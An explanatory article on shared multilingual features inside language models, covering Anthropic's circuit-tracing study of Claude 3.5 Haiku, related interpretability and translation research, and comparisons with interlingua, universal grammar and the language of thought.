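# Shared multilingual features in language models and the comparisons with mentalese, universal grammar and interlingua

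## What Anthropic found inside Claude

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Models such as Anthropic's Claude do this in dozens of languages, and they could use a separate system for each language or one system for all of them. Much of the evidence for a common system comes from shared multilingual features, which are patterns of internal activity that become active for the same concept in several languages. For example, one pattern might respond to "small" in English, "petit" in French and 小 in Chinese.

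The best-known report of these features is Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post of 27 March 2025 about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. Anthropic wrote that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages", which suggested that it has "a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" "Sometimes" limits the claim to part of what the model does, and "a kind of" marks the phrase as a comparison. Such hedges tend to get lost when others repeat a claim. The Decoder's news report on the research, *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, left out "a kind of" and attributed the phrase "universal language of thought" to the researchers.

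The post summarises a long technical paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which the phrase "language of thought" never appears. The closest wording comes near the end, where Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "in a sense" translates concepts into a common "universal mental language". Elsewhere they use more technical terms such as "multilingual features" and "language-agnostic".

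The finding can be compared with three older ideas. Translation engineers have long discussed an interlingua, a language-neutral representation that a system converts every source text into and produces every target text from. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) applies the word to language models. Noam Chomsky proposed a universal grammar, an inborn human capacity, specific to language, that limits which grammars are possible. The phrase "language of thought" belongs to a theory Jerry Fodor revived in 1975, which holds that people think in mentalese, an inner language of sentence-like symbols. How well each idea fits the finding depends on what the researchers measured.

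### Features, graphs and interventions

Claude 3.5 Haiku splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks) and passes them through a series of layers before predicting each token. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between positions in the text, so information from the word "small" can affect processing at the end of the sentence. The rest of the layer consists of artificial neurons, which process the information at each position separately.

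Lindsey and colleagues held the then-standard view that single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts, because one neuron often has several unrelated functions. So they trained a second network to imitate the neurons using far more units, only a few of which are active at any moment. This replacement model is a cross-layer transcoder, meaning that a unit in one layer can feed directly into any later layer. Its 30 million units are the features.

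The researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to "başkenti" in Turkish, "ibu kota" in Indonesian and राजधानी in Hindi, all of which roughly mean "capital". Some features respond to more than ordinary sentences. *Visual Features Across Modalities*, by Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, describes one that is active on the eyes of a face drawn in keyboard characters, on eyes in the code for a drawing, and on prose in various languages. At least some features therefore track what can fairly be called concepts, though the labels are people's rough interpretations of the examples and miss a good deal of detail.

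The researchers used these features to draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt, a diagram of which features influenced which others and the output. They pruned weak connections and grouped related features by hand. The graph describes the replacement model, which copies Claude imperfectly, so it provides only a hypothesis about Claude. To test that hypothesis, the researchers suppressed, boosted or swapped the features' activity in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They finalized their labels and groups before running these tests.

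Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the successes, which they call "existence proofs". The multilingual case is one of these, so it can show that a shared mechanism exists but not how much of Claude's work uses it.

### The opposite of "small"

The researchers gave Claude the same unfinished sentence in English (*The opposite of "small" is "*), French (*Le contraire de "petit" est "*) and Chinese. Each prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. Claude predicted "large", "grand" and 大 ("big").

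The paper traces the French graph most closely. The word "contraire" reaches the model in two fragments, and features in the graph rejoin them and activate multilingual features for the idea of an opposite. At "petit", early features for small size activate. At the final position, a group of antonym features activates in the middle layers and, with smallness as the input, leads to features for largeness. Within the first few layers, a separate set of features has already detected that the open quotation mark belongs to a French text. Those features activate the French output for "large", and the model produces "grand". The Chinese graph has the same antonym, smallness and largeness groups, with Chinese features in place of the French ones. The English graph is also similar, although English is privileged as the default output.

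Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and an output language. On their account, only the output language differs between the prompts.

The groups labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, which keep only features that noticeably influenced the answer. So the three languages activated mostly the same features but differed considerably in which ones influenced the answer. They share the same circuit at the level of groups, but only partly at the level of individual features.

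The graph is also missing the step in the middle that turns "opposite" and "small" into "large". The method copies Claude's attention patterns and treats them as fixed, so it cannot explain why attention drew on one position and not another. The antonym features seem to work by changing where attention draws from, so the method cannot show this step. The researchers describe it as a kind of "counterexample" to their own analysis.

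*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, raises a more general concern about cross-layer transcoders. In a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew, the transcoder could rewrite a long chain of steps as a sum of short ones. This matched the model's behaviour but misdescribed how the model produced it. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. If that happened here, the antonym graph could show the steps in the wrong order even where the features are right.

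### Swapping the parts

The interventions are better evidence than the graph because the researchers ran them on Claude itself and judged them mainly by the word it produced. They replaced the operation, the operand and the output language in turn. In the table, a multiplier shows how strongly they activated a group of features relative to its normal level. A negative multiplier means they pushed the group's activity below zero.

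| Part replaced | Settings | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | large | grand | 大 ("big") |
| Operation: antonym to synonym | antonym −5×, synonym +6× | little | minuscule | a word for "tiny" |
| Operand: small to hot | small −0.5×, hot +1.5× | cold | froid ("cold") | a word for "cold" |
| Output language | old language −5×, new language +6× | 大 ("big") | big | grand |

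The strongest single result in the multilingual study is that features taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features came from the prompt *A synonym of "small" is "*, and the "hot" features came from another English prompt. Both sets produced French words when inserted into the French sentence and Chinese words when inserted into the Chinese one. If Claude had separate antonym mechanisms for each language, features from an English sentence should have either done nothing in a French one or produced an English word.

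The synonym swap calls for some caution because it used six times the activity that those features show on a real synonym prompt. Lindsey and colleagues themselves call this an "unnatural strength", and no ordinary text would put the model in that state. The answer changed at about four times normal activity. Elsewhere in the paper, in a study of why Claude invents facts, they take the need for high settings as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism, and the same reading seems fair here. However, the answer changed at a fairly similar strength in all three languages, as one would expect if the same component were being pushed each time. The operand swap raises fewer doubts because one and a half times normal activity was enough.

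The researchers also changed the output language by replacing the early features that register which language the text is in, while leaving the operation and the operand alone. The French prompt then produced "big" and the Chinese prompt produced "grand". Both answers still meant "large", so the concept and the output language are at least partly separable.

The evidence so far comes from one easy problem. The paper adds three more prompts, on the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold, and again finds a small set of features active in English, French and Chinese. These features made up only 0.8 to 2.6 per cent of the nodes in each graph, but 10 to 58 per cent of the paths ran through them. That share is large for so few features, though at the low end 90 per cent of the paths bypassed them. The gold prompt is a weaker test of output than the others because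 the answer is "Au" in every language.

### Measuring the overlap

A handful of prompts cannot establish how common shared features are, so Lindsey and colleagues also took a broader measurement. They collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For every text they recorded which features became active anywhere in it, layer by layer. Then, for each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If *A* is the set of features active on the English paragraph and *B* the set active on its French translation, then

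overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For example, suppose that in some layer the English paragraph activates 8 features and the French version 7, and that 5 of these are the same. Then 10 different features are active across the two texts, and the overlap is 5/10, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the two versions activate exactly the same features. Some features will be shared by chance or because they respond to almost any text, so the researchers also compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an unrelated French paragraph also activated 7 features but shared only 2 with the English one, its score would be 2/13, or about 0.15. The gap between the two scores is the evidence for shared multilingual features.

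In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the overlap was low in the first layers, highest in the middle ones and low again at the end. This fits the antonym graph, in which the model moves from particular words to concepts and back to particular words. But the chart's scale is marked only up to 0.3, so even the middle layers were far from using a common code. Most features active on a paragraph or its translation were active on only one of them.

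The researchers ran the same test on a smaller, 18-layer research model, which *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, uses for its examples. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model. The gap was widest for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which use different scripts. Both models shared more features between English and French, and the gap there was smaller. Spelling can help a model match "color" with "couleur" but not with 颜色, so a model that links "color" with 颜色 has presumably learned something about meaning. However, a comparison of only two models is weak evidence of a trend.

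The score is less stable than it looked. In an informal note, *Features & In-context learning*, Jermyn and Gurnee found that overlap rises as the text samples get longer. One explanation they raised is that spurious activations dominate the score. A feature counts if it is active anywhere in a text, however briefly, and a longer text gives every feature more chances to activate. The score could also understate overlap, because the replacement model may split one concept between two features, one active in English and the other in Chinese. The absolute figures therefore deserve little weight, but comparisons between layers, or between models given the same texts, are more reliable.

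Anthropic also concluded that Claude may be able to learn something in one language and use it in another. Shared features would make that easier, but neither the swaps nor the overlap score tests whether Claude can do this.

### Other models, and later Claudes

Shared features also appear in models other than Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) used cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs to examine models trained for the study on different mixtures of languages. It found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing emerging in the later layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies the same overlap ratio only to the features most associated with toxic text in each language. Some of these are shared, particularly in the middle layers, but the overlap is much weaker between distant languages than between related ones.

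The peak in the middle layers looks less general. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five models and finds that the pattern depends on the model family. In the Qwen models the shared fraction rises steadily with depth, while Gemma, Google's open model, shares about 90 per cent of its features from the start. The paper's measure differs from Anthropic's, so that 90 per cent isn't comparable with Claude's 0.3. The shape of the curve is more informative, and it suggests that "concepts in the middle, words at the ends" describes only some models.

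There seems to be no public repeat of the overlap measurement on a Claude model later than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now old. Anthropic has, however, tested a later model on the antonym question with a different technique. In July 2026 it published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, along with a plain-language post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The technique estimates, for each word in the model's vocabulary, which internal activity tends to make the model produce that word now or later. Researchers can then describe a moment of processing as a short list of words that the model is poised to say. The J-space is their name for the part of the activity that such a list can capture.

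Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the antonym of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), as its predecessor had, but in the middle layers the list of words included the English "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the activity for those two English words with the activity for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"), so the English words were part of the computation. The researchers concluded that the model "in some sense" thinks in English at that stage. The instrument somewhat favours this result, because it can display only words in the vocabulary and not a concept that belongs to no language. The J-space also accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, so features of the kind found in Claude 3.5 Haiku could exist outside it.

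## Is the shared space an interlingua?

An interlingua is appealing largely because it reduces the number of translators needed. Translating directly between any two of 30 languages takes 30 × 29 = 870 one-way translators, since each language needs one into each of the other 29. With an interlingua, each language needs only one converter into the common form and one out of it, or 60 in all. In general, *n* languages need *n*(*n* − 1) direct translators but only 2*n* converters. *Towards Interlingua Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that a common form also allows translation between two languages that the system was not trained on as a pair.

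A pivot language reduces the number of translators almost as much. If every translation goes through English, 30 languages need only 58 translators. But distinctions that English lacks can get lost. French has "tu" for a friend and "vous" for a stranger, and German has "du" and "Sie", but English has only "you". A French sentence translated into German through English can therefore end up with the wrong pronoun. An interlingua should preserve such distinctions. For language models, the questions are whether they convert text into a common form at all and, if so, whether that form is neutral or simply English.

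Engineers first tried to write interlinguas by hand. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to proposals from 1958 and 1968 for a logical notation. Later systems, such as Verbmobil, used an abstract syntax common to all their languages. These hand-built interlinguas tended to be incomplete and hard to extend to new languages.

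Neural networks made it possible to learn a common form instead. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained single networks on up to twelve language pairs, marking the start of each input with the target language. The networks could translate between some languages that had not been paired in training, and the researchers saw hints of a "universal interlingua representation". *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) added a component designed to produce a language-neutral form. The model with this component improved on the single-network approach for untrained pairs such as French and Russian.

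If language models have an interlingua, it developed as a by-product of learning to predict text rather than by design.

### Testing translation for a common form

*The Interlingua Hypothesis*, which Jacob Brinton and three colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in October 2026, turns the idea into a prediction. If a model converts the source text into a common form and then writes the target text from it, quality should depend on how well the model handles each language separately. It should not depend on how the two languages go together. For a source language *S* and a target language *T*,

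quality(*S* → *T*) = *a* + *b* × skill(*S*) + *c* × skill(*T*)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. For example, if switching the source from French to Hindi costs five points when the target is German, it should also cost five points when the target is Turkish. A model with a separate mechanism for each pair would have no reason to follow that pattern.

The researchers tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, and measured skill with tests in one language at a time. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions was the best predictor, accounting for 74 per cent of the variation in translation quality across 18 languages in Llama and 51 per cent in Aya. A grammar test accounted for less than 35 per cent in both, partly because the models scored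 near the maximum in many languages. Adding a term that multiplies the two skills together improved the fit by at most 0.4 percentage points.

That extra term can detect whether skill in the source language matters more when skill in the target is high, but not whether a particular pair, such as Spanish and Portuguese, is unusually easy. Another analysis in the paper tests this better. The researchers gave each of 24 languages one score as a source and one as a target, both calculated from the translations themselves. Adding the two scores reproduced 93 per cent of the variation in Llama's results and 88 per cent in Aya's, so any special advantages for particular pairs can explain only what remains. However, the target language accounts for most of the fit. In Llama, the variance between target languages was about nine times the variance between source languages, though BLEU may exaggerate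 this difference because it rewards exact wording.

The attention in each layer of a model is divided into many small units called heads. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* also estimates how much each head contributes to a correct translation, by comparing prompts that contain the right source sentence with prompts that contain a different one. It does this for all 56 directions between eight languages, including Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew. Nine of Llama's ten most important heads ranked among the top 30 in every direction, and the tenth did so in 55.

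Disabling the ten heads that most favoured correct translations lowered BLEU about twice as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. It also made the models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the knowledge questions, which involve no translation. But on the grammar test, disabling these heads hurt performance about as much as disabling random ones, and in Aya it hurt less. This is decent evidence that the models reuse their translation heads for factual questions, but very little evidence that they reuse them for grammar.

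The third experiment used Xhosa, a southern African language that is scarce in training data. If translation runs through a common form, a model should get better at translating Xhosa after training on more Xhosa text, even without paired translations. The researchers trained copies of Llama and a smaller model, TinyAya-3B, on 100 million more tokens. Some copies received ordinary text, four-fifths of it in Xhosa, and others received Xhosa sentences paired with English translations. The table shows the resulting BLEU scores.

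| Direction | Model | Before | After ordinary text | After paired translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English | Llama | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa to English | TinyAya | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English to Xhosa | Llama | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English to Xhosa | TinyAya | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

For translation into English, ordinary text produced 99 per cent of the gain that paired translations did in Llama and 73 per cent in TinyAya. For translation into Xhosa, it produced less than 40 per cent of the gain in Llama but slightly more than paired translations did in TinyAya. The Xhosa scores were all so low that the translations were presumably close to useless. The models' original training may have included translated texts, so the experiment shows that a finished model can improve without further translations, but not that it could have developed a common form without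 any translations.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the common form more directly by manipulating single concepts. They compared two possibilities. A model might represent a concept and its language separately, so that the activity for French "livre" is roughly a part for "book" plus a part for French. Alternatively, the two might be inseparable, in which case the model would need a different translation routine for each pair of languages. If they are separate, averaging the activity over *k* languages leaves the concept intact:

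average = concept + (language₁ + … + languageₖ) / *k*

If they are inseparable, the average should be a muddle that no routine can handle.

The researchers had Llama 2 7B translate a French word, such as the one for "lemon", into Chinese, but replaced the model's activity for that word with the average activity for another concept, such as "book", taken from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The model produced the Chinese for "book", and gave it a higher probability than when the replacement came from German alone. Averaging over different prompts in the same languages did not produce this improvement, so the benefit did not come merely from smoothing out noise. Several other models behaved the same way.

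This is good evidence that the models can separate a concept from its language, at least for simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues did not test words that have no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A neutral common form would matter most for such words.

### Is the common form just English?

Most of these results would look similar if the common form were English. A model that translated everything through English would show little effect from the particular language pair, and it would translate Xhosa better once it got better at reading Xhosa. The averaged concept could also be the English word "book", since averaging five copies of the same word's representation gives that same representation.

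Some early evidence suggested that the shared space leans towards English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. They used the logit lens, a technique that decodes the activity in a middle layer into words as if it came from the last layer. When Llama-2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers decoded as "flower", and the Chinese 花 appeared only towards the end. Wendler and colleagues took this as evidence that the model works in an abstract concept space that lies closer to English than to other languages, not that it translates into English and then into Chinese.

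Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, attributed a larger role to English. They had four open models write sentences in several languages and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71 per cent of the words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B. Of the four, Aya was trained on the most languages and Gemma on the fewest, so how much a model relies on English probably depends in part on its training data. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they seldom appeared for words such as articles and prepositions.

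Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic by adding activity recorded from sentences about that topic. English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that the language of those sentences should make little difference in a neutral space.

The steering result is stronger evidence than the logit lens result because steering changed what the models wrote. But activity recorded from English might work better simply because the models have seen far more English and represent its words more cleanly. The same study also found signs of a language-neutral form. Blending the activity for a fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch, had little effect on accuracy but changed the language of the answer.

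Claude 3.5 Haiku has multilingual features and produces English by default, which suggests how the two views might fit together. A neutral concept in such a model could still decode as an English word, because the model would produce that word if nothing redirected it. This would also help explain a result in MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025), where researchers could read English words out of models that were processing arithmetic and computer code. The English words in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space may have a similar origin, although swapping them changed the model's Chinese answer.

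A cleaner test of whether sharing depends on English is to train a model without any. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, did this with small models of their own. Four models learned from five languages, with English making up between 90 and 20 per cent of the text. Another learned from equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. For each feature, the researchers calculated *p*ₗ, the share of its active passages that were in language *l*, and from these shares the entropy

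*H* = −Σ *p*ₗ log *p*ₗ

The rescaled score runs from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all of them. In each model, the average score was highest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late layers, and the model without English showed the same curve as the others.

Sharing therefore does not require English or any other dominant language. However, as the proportion of English in training rose, the overlap between the features of other languages and those of English rose from 77 to 84 per cent. English seems to make the common form more like its own, but not to create it. The main caveat is that these models were about 45 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. Harrasse and colleagues saw the same layer pattern in an existing Llama model with about a billion parameters, but that model's training included English.

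### Gaps between languages

The shared space does much of the job of an interlingua for languages with plenty of training text, but it serves other languages less well. Wilie and colleagues gave open models the same sentences in 31 languages and measured how closely each neuron's activity in one language tracked its activity in another. The match was strong between two languages with abundant training text and weaker when either had little. It was also stronger within a language family or region than across them. In the middle layers of one model, Aya Expanse, even unrelated languages such as Chinese and French overlapped, but some others remained apart. Wilie and colleagues describe a shared core along with fragments that align with it only partly.

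Weak alignment for rarer languages is compatible with an interlingua that has some poor converters. The closer alignment between related languages is harder to explain this way, because a language with a poor converter should align badly with every other language, including its relatives. It suggests that some of the sharing is limited to language families. This need not contradict the translation results, since family effects could account for part of the 7 to 12 per cent of variation that the separate source and target scores did not explain.

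Models also fail to carry knowledge from one language to another. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. It correctly answered Washington in English but answered Toronto in Italian. On a test of similar multi-step questions, the model was right 23 per cent of the time in English, 20 per cent in Italian, 12 per cent in Arabic and 9 per cent in Hebrew.

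Sun and colleagues argue that the model stores facts in a form shared across languages but fails to retrieve them when asked in some languages. The same neurons for the United States were active in English, Chinese and Arabic, but on the Italian question an attention head drew on neurons for Canada instead. When the researchers boosted the neurons for the United States and suppressed those for Canada, the Italian answer changed to Washington. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervention supplied the step that the model got wrong.

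A training experiment supports their account better. The researchers adjusted only the 40 most important attention heads, using only Japanese examples. Accuracy rose from 10 to 20 per cent in Japanese and at least slightly in the seven other languages they tested, including from 20 to 22 per cent in Italian. Some of the improvement may come from practice with that type of question. Still, if each language had separate machinery for recalling facts, training in Japanese should have done little for Italian. The result is also some evidence, from a different model, for the transfer between languages that Anthropic suggested but did not test in Claude.

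Claude's own behaviour varies by language too. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. It used Claude to label the values each reply expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of its quality. Anthropic does not yet know why replies differ, though uneven training data is one possible cause. The Decoder noted that the company could not fully rule out language bias in the labels.

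These differences are weaker evidence against a common form than the failures on factual questions. A Hindi reply could be warmer because the model assessed the plan more favourably, or because it made the same assessment and expressed it according to Hindi conventions. Only the first explanation would count against the interlingua comparison, and a study of finished replies cannot separate the two.

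## Is it a universal grammar?

Noam Chomsky proposed universal grammar to explain how children learn their language from limited evidence. A child who hears "The key is on the table" and "The keys are on the table" could conclude that the verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the nearest noun. Both rules fit these sentences, and they give different results only in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular. Children end up with the subject rule, which Chomsky attributed to an inborn bias towards rules based on sentence structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

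*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes universal grammar as unique to humans and specific to language. Universal grammar should also explain why languages resemble one another, since children could not acquire a language outside its limits. It mainly concerns syntax, the rules for combining words into phrases and sentences, rather than what words mean.

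The structure inside a language model could resemble universal grammar in three ways: it could be shared across languages, grammatical, or innate. Anthropic's antonym experiment bears only on whether the structure is shared, because smallness and oppositeness are meanings rather than parts of grammar.

### Meaning or grammar?

David Noel Ng (2026), in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, argues that models show Chomsky to be half right. On this view there is a universal structure beneath all languages, but it consists of meaning rather than syntax, and models learn it rather than starting with it. (The hypothesis in the title is that people's language shapes or limits their thoughts.)

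Ng took one sentence on each of eight topics, such as cooking and law, in eight languages, and ran all 64 sentences through four open models. At every layer, Ng compared the activity for each pair of sentences using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the averages for one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B.

| Type of pair | Example | Number of pairs | Average similarity |
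|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, different language | Photosynthesis in Hindi and in Japanese | 224 | 0.902 |
| Same language, different content | Photosynthesis and soup, both in Hindi | 224 | 0.891 |
| Different language and content | Photosynthesis in English, a poem in Arabic | 1,568 | 0.829 |

Compared with pairs that share neither content nor language, shared content adds 0.073 (0.902 − 0.829) and shared language adds 0.062 (0.891 − 0.829). Content matters only slightly more than language, which is hard to reconcile with Ng's remark that language identity has "almost vanished" in the middle layers.

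The averages may understate the effect there. Ng does not say which of the model's 64 layers they cover, and content outweighs language only between about layers 10 and 45. Ng also describes the figures as centred, meaning the average activity at each layer was subtracted. The 64 patterns should then roughly cancel out, with an average similarity near zero over all pairs, so figures above 0.8 look uncentred. The general pattern is more reliable than the size of the effect, because all four models showed it.

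Even a large effect would not show whether grammar is shared, because Ng chose the sentences to differ in topic, and no group of them has the same construction but different content. Ng points out that the sentences do not cluster by the word order of their languages, but the plots show only the two directions in which the sentences vary most, and grammar could be represented in the others. Translations also tend to preserve grammar along with meaning. For example, Ng's sentence about rising interest rates opens with a subordinate clause in all eight languages, so some of the 0.073 may come from shared grammar.

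A second experiment by Ng counts more clearly against the comparison with Chomsky. Ng expressed 12 topics in English, Python code and mathematical notation. In a few middle layers of one model, representations of the same topic in different forms were slightly more similar than representations of different topics in the same form. If the shared space also holds code and formulas, it differs from universal grammar, which is supposed to be specific to human language.

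### Grammatical features and circuits

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked directly for grammatical concepts in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They ran the models on grammatically labelled sentences in 23 languages and split the activity in the middle layer into features. For each language and each concept, such as past tense, they trained a classifier to detect the concept from the model's activity and listed the 32 features that influenced the classifier most. The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50 per cent, measured by the same kind of ratio Anthropic used. One feature ranked among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

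The researchers then removed features to see which ones the classifiers depended on. In Llama, removing every feature on at least two languages' lists reduced average performance to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64 per cent, so this small set accounts for most of the drop.

A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so the translation experiment is more important. As Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, the researchers changed the activity of a single feature for number, gender or tense. This often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a masculine form into a feminine one, usually without altering the other grammatical properties they checked. Some concepts, though, needed more than one feature. The researchers also had to tune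 the settings for each concept and language, often pushed features well beyond their natural levels, and sometimes got nonsense.

These results contradict Ng's claim that models share meaning and not grammar, though number and tense are partly matters of meaning. A feature for plural nouns might represent the idea of more than one thing. Grammatical gender is better evidence of shared grammar, because nothing about a table explains why the word for it is feminine in French. But number, tense and gender are categories, and universal grammar is mostly about rules. A shared feature for "plural" does not show that a model uses the same rule in every language to make verbs agree with their subjects.

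Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, studied a process instead. They gave models short texts in which, for example, Susan and Mary go to a bar and Susan hands a drink to someone. The text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Earlier research on the English model GPT-2 had found that some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and others copy the remaining name. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, mostly the same heads performed these functions in English and Chinese. The correlation between how often each head was active in English and in Chinese was 0.72, compared with only 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one in English.

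The researchers also compared GPT-2 with CPM, a Chinese model of the same size and design. The two models were trained separately on different texts, yet they developed nearly the same circuit. GPT-2 had some heads that made the names less likely as answers, which CPM lacked, and CPM had a head that suppressed the repeated name by a different route. CPM ranked the right name first 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 97.5 per cent for GPT-2.

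A model's internal mechanisms also differ where the languages differ. For example, English verbs usually change form in the past tense, while Chinese verbs do not. In Qwen2-0.5B, another multilingual model, attention heads that copy the verb were active in both languages, but a past-tense head was frequently active only in English.

The match between GPT-2 and CPM is the closest thing here to a universal structure, since neither model could have learned it from the other's language. But the two models have the same architecture and face the same problem, which may have few good solutions. The problem also involves little grammar, as the circuit detects a repeated name rather than analysing the sentence's structure. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), notes that models reuse this circuit in other tasks with similar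 steps.

### Learned or inborn?

A language model starts training with random weights and has no features for tense or gender until it has processed a lot of text. Its architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others, but it can learn from computer code as well as from English. The shared features in Claude and Llama are therefore not an inborn grammar.

They also do not show that children lack a universal grammar. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson estimate that children hear roughly seven to ten million words a year. A ten-year-old has therefore heard at most about 100 million words. The Qwen2.5 models trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times as many. An inborn grammar could explain how children learn from so much less. People also wrote most of the text that models learn from. If universal grammar has shaped every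 human language, a model without it could still pick up its effects from that text.

Sometimes even the extra data is not enough. Ármannsson and colleagues tested leading models from 2024 on a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the correct sentences and 0.3 per cent of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words. Newer models may do better, but success in English did not guarantee success in Icelandic.

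Experiments with models can, however, challenge the argument that nobody could learn a grammar without an inborn one. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text where the subject always stood next to its verb. The text therefore fitted both a rule that verbs agree with their subject and a rule that they agree with the nearest noun. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", as people do. But the rule a model learns also depends on how it is trained. Some earlier networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order, while networks trained on the same data with a different objective learned the structural rule.

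Futrell and Mahowald accept that every learner needs biases, but argue that these can be soft preferences rather than strict limits and need not be specific to language. One example is information locality, a preference for keeping words that help predict each other close together. Human languages tend to do this, and models learn more easily from text that does. In a reply to their critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they write that language models "do not argue against innate biases", only against the view that those biases must be narrowly linguistic and absolute.

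Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, defend the Chomskyan position and call the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that the human mind generates hierarchical structures, which children can build with very little input, while a language model only analyses the probabilities of strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn hierarchical structure from strings, just as children learn it from a stream of sound. The agreement experiment supports Futrell and Mahowald's claim about what a system can learn, but it doesn't show how children learn. Bolhuis and colleagues also object that models can learn languages that no child could.

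### Impossible languages

Linguists call a language "impossible" if universal grammar should prevent people from acquiring it normally. One example is a language that puts a marker exactly four words after each verb, since human grammars do not seem to have rules that depend on counting words this way. If models learn such languages as easily as real ones, they lack the limits that universal grammar is supposed to impose.

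In 2024 Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained GPT-2 on ordinary English and on several altered versions. It learned ordinary English fastest. But in another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Bowers and Mitchell object that the hardest version shuffled the words at random, so it had no rule to learn. Another difficult version used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, which made it more like many languages than one. Several versions with simpler rules were almost as easy to learn as English.

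Results from other languages weaken the case further. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compared several real languages with altered versions of each and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages. The models often did better on the altered versions.

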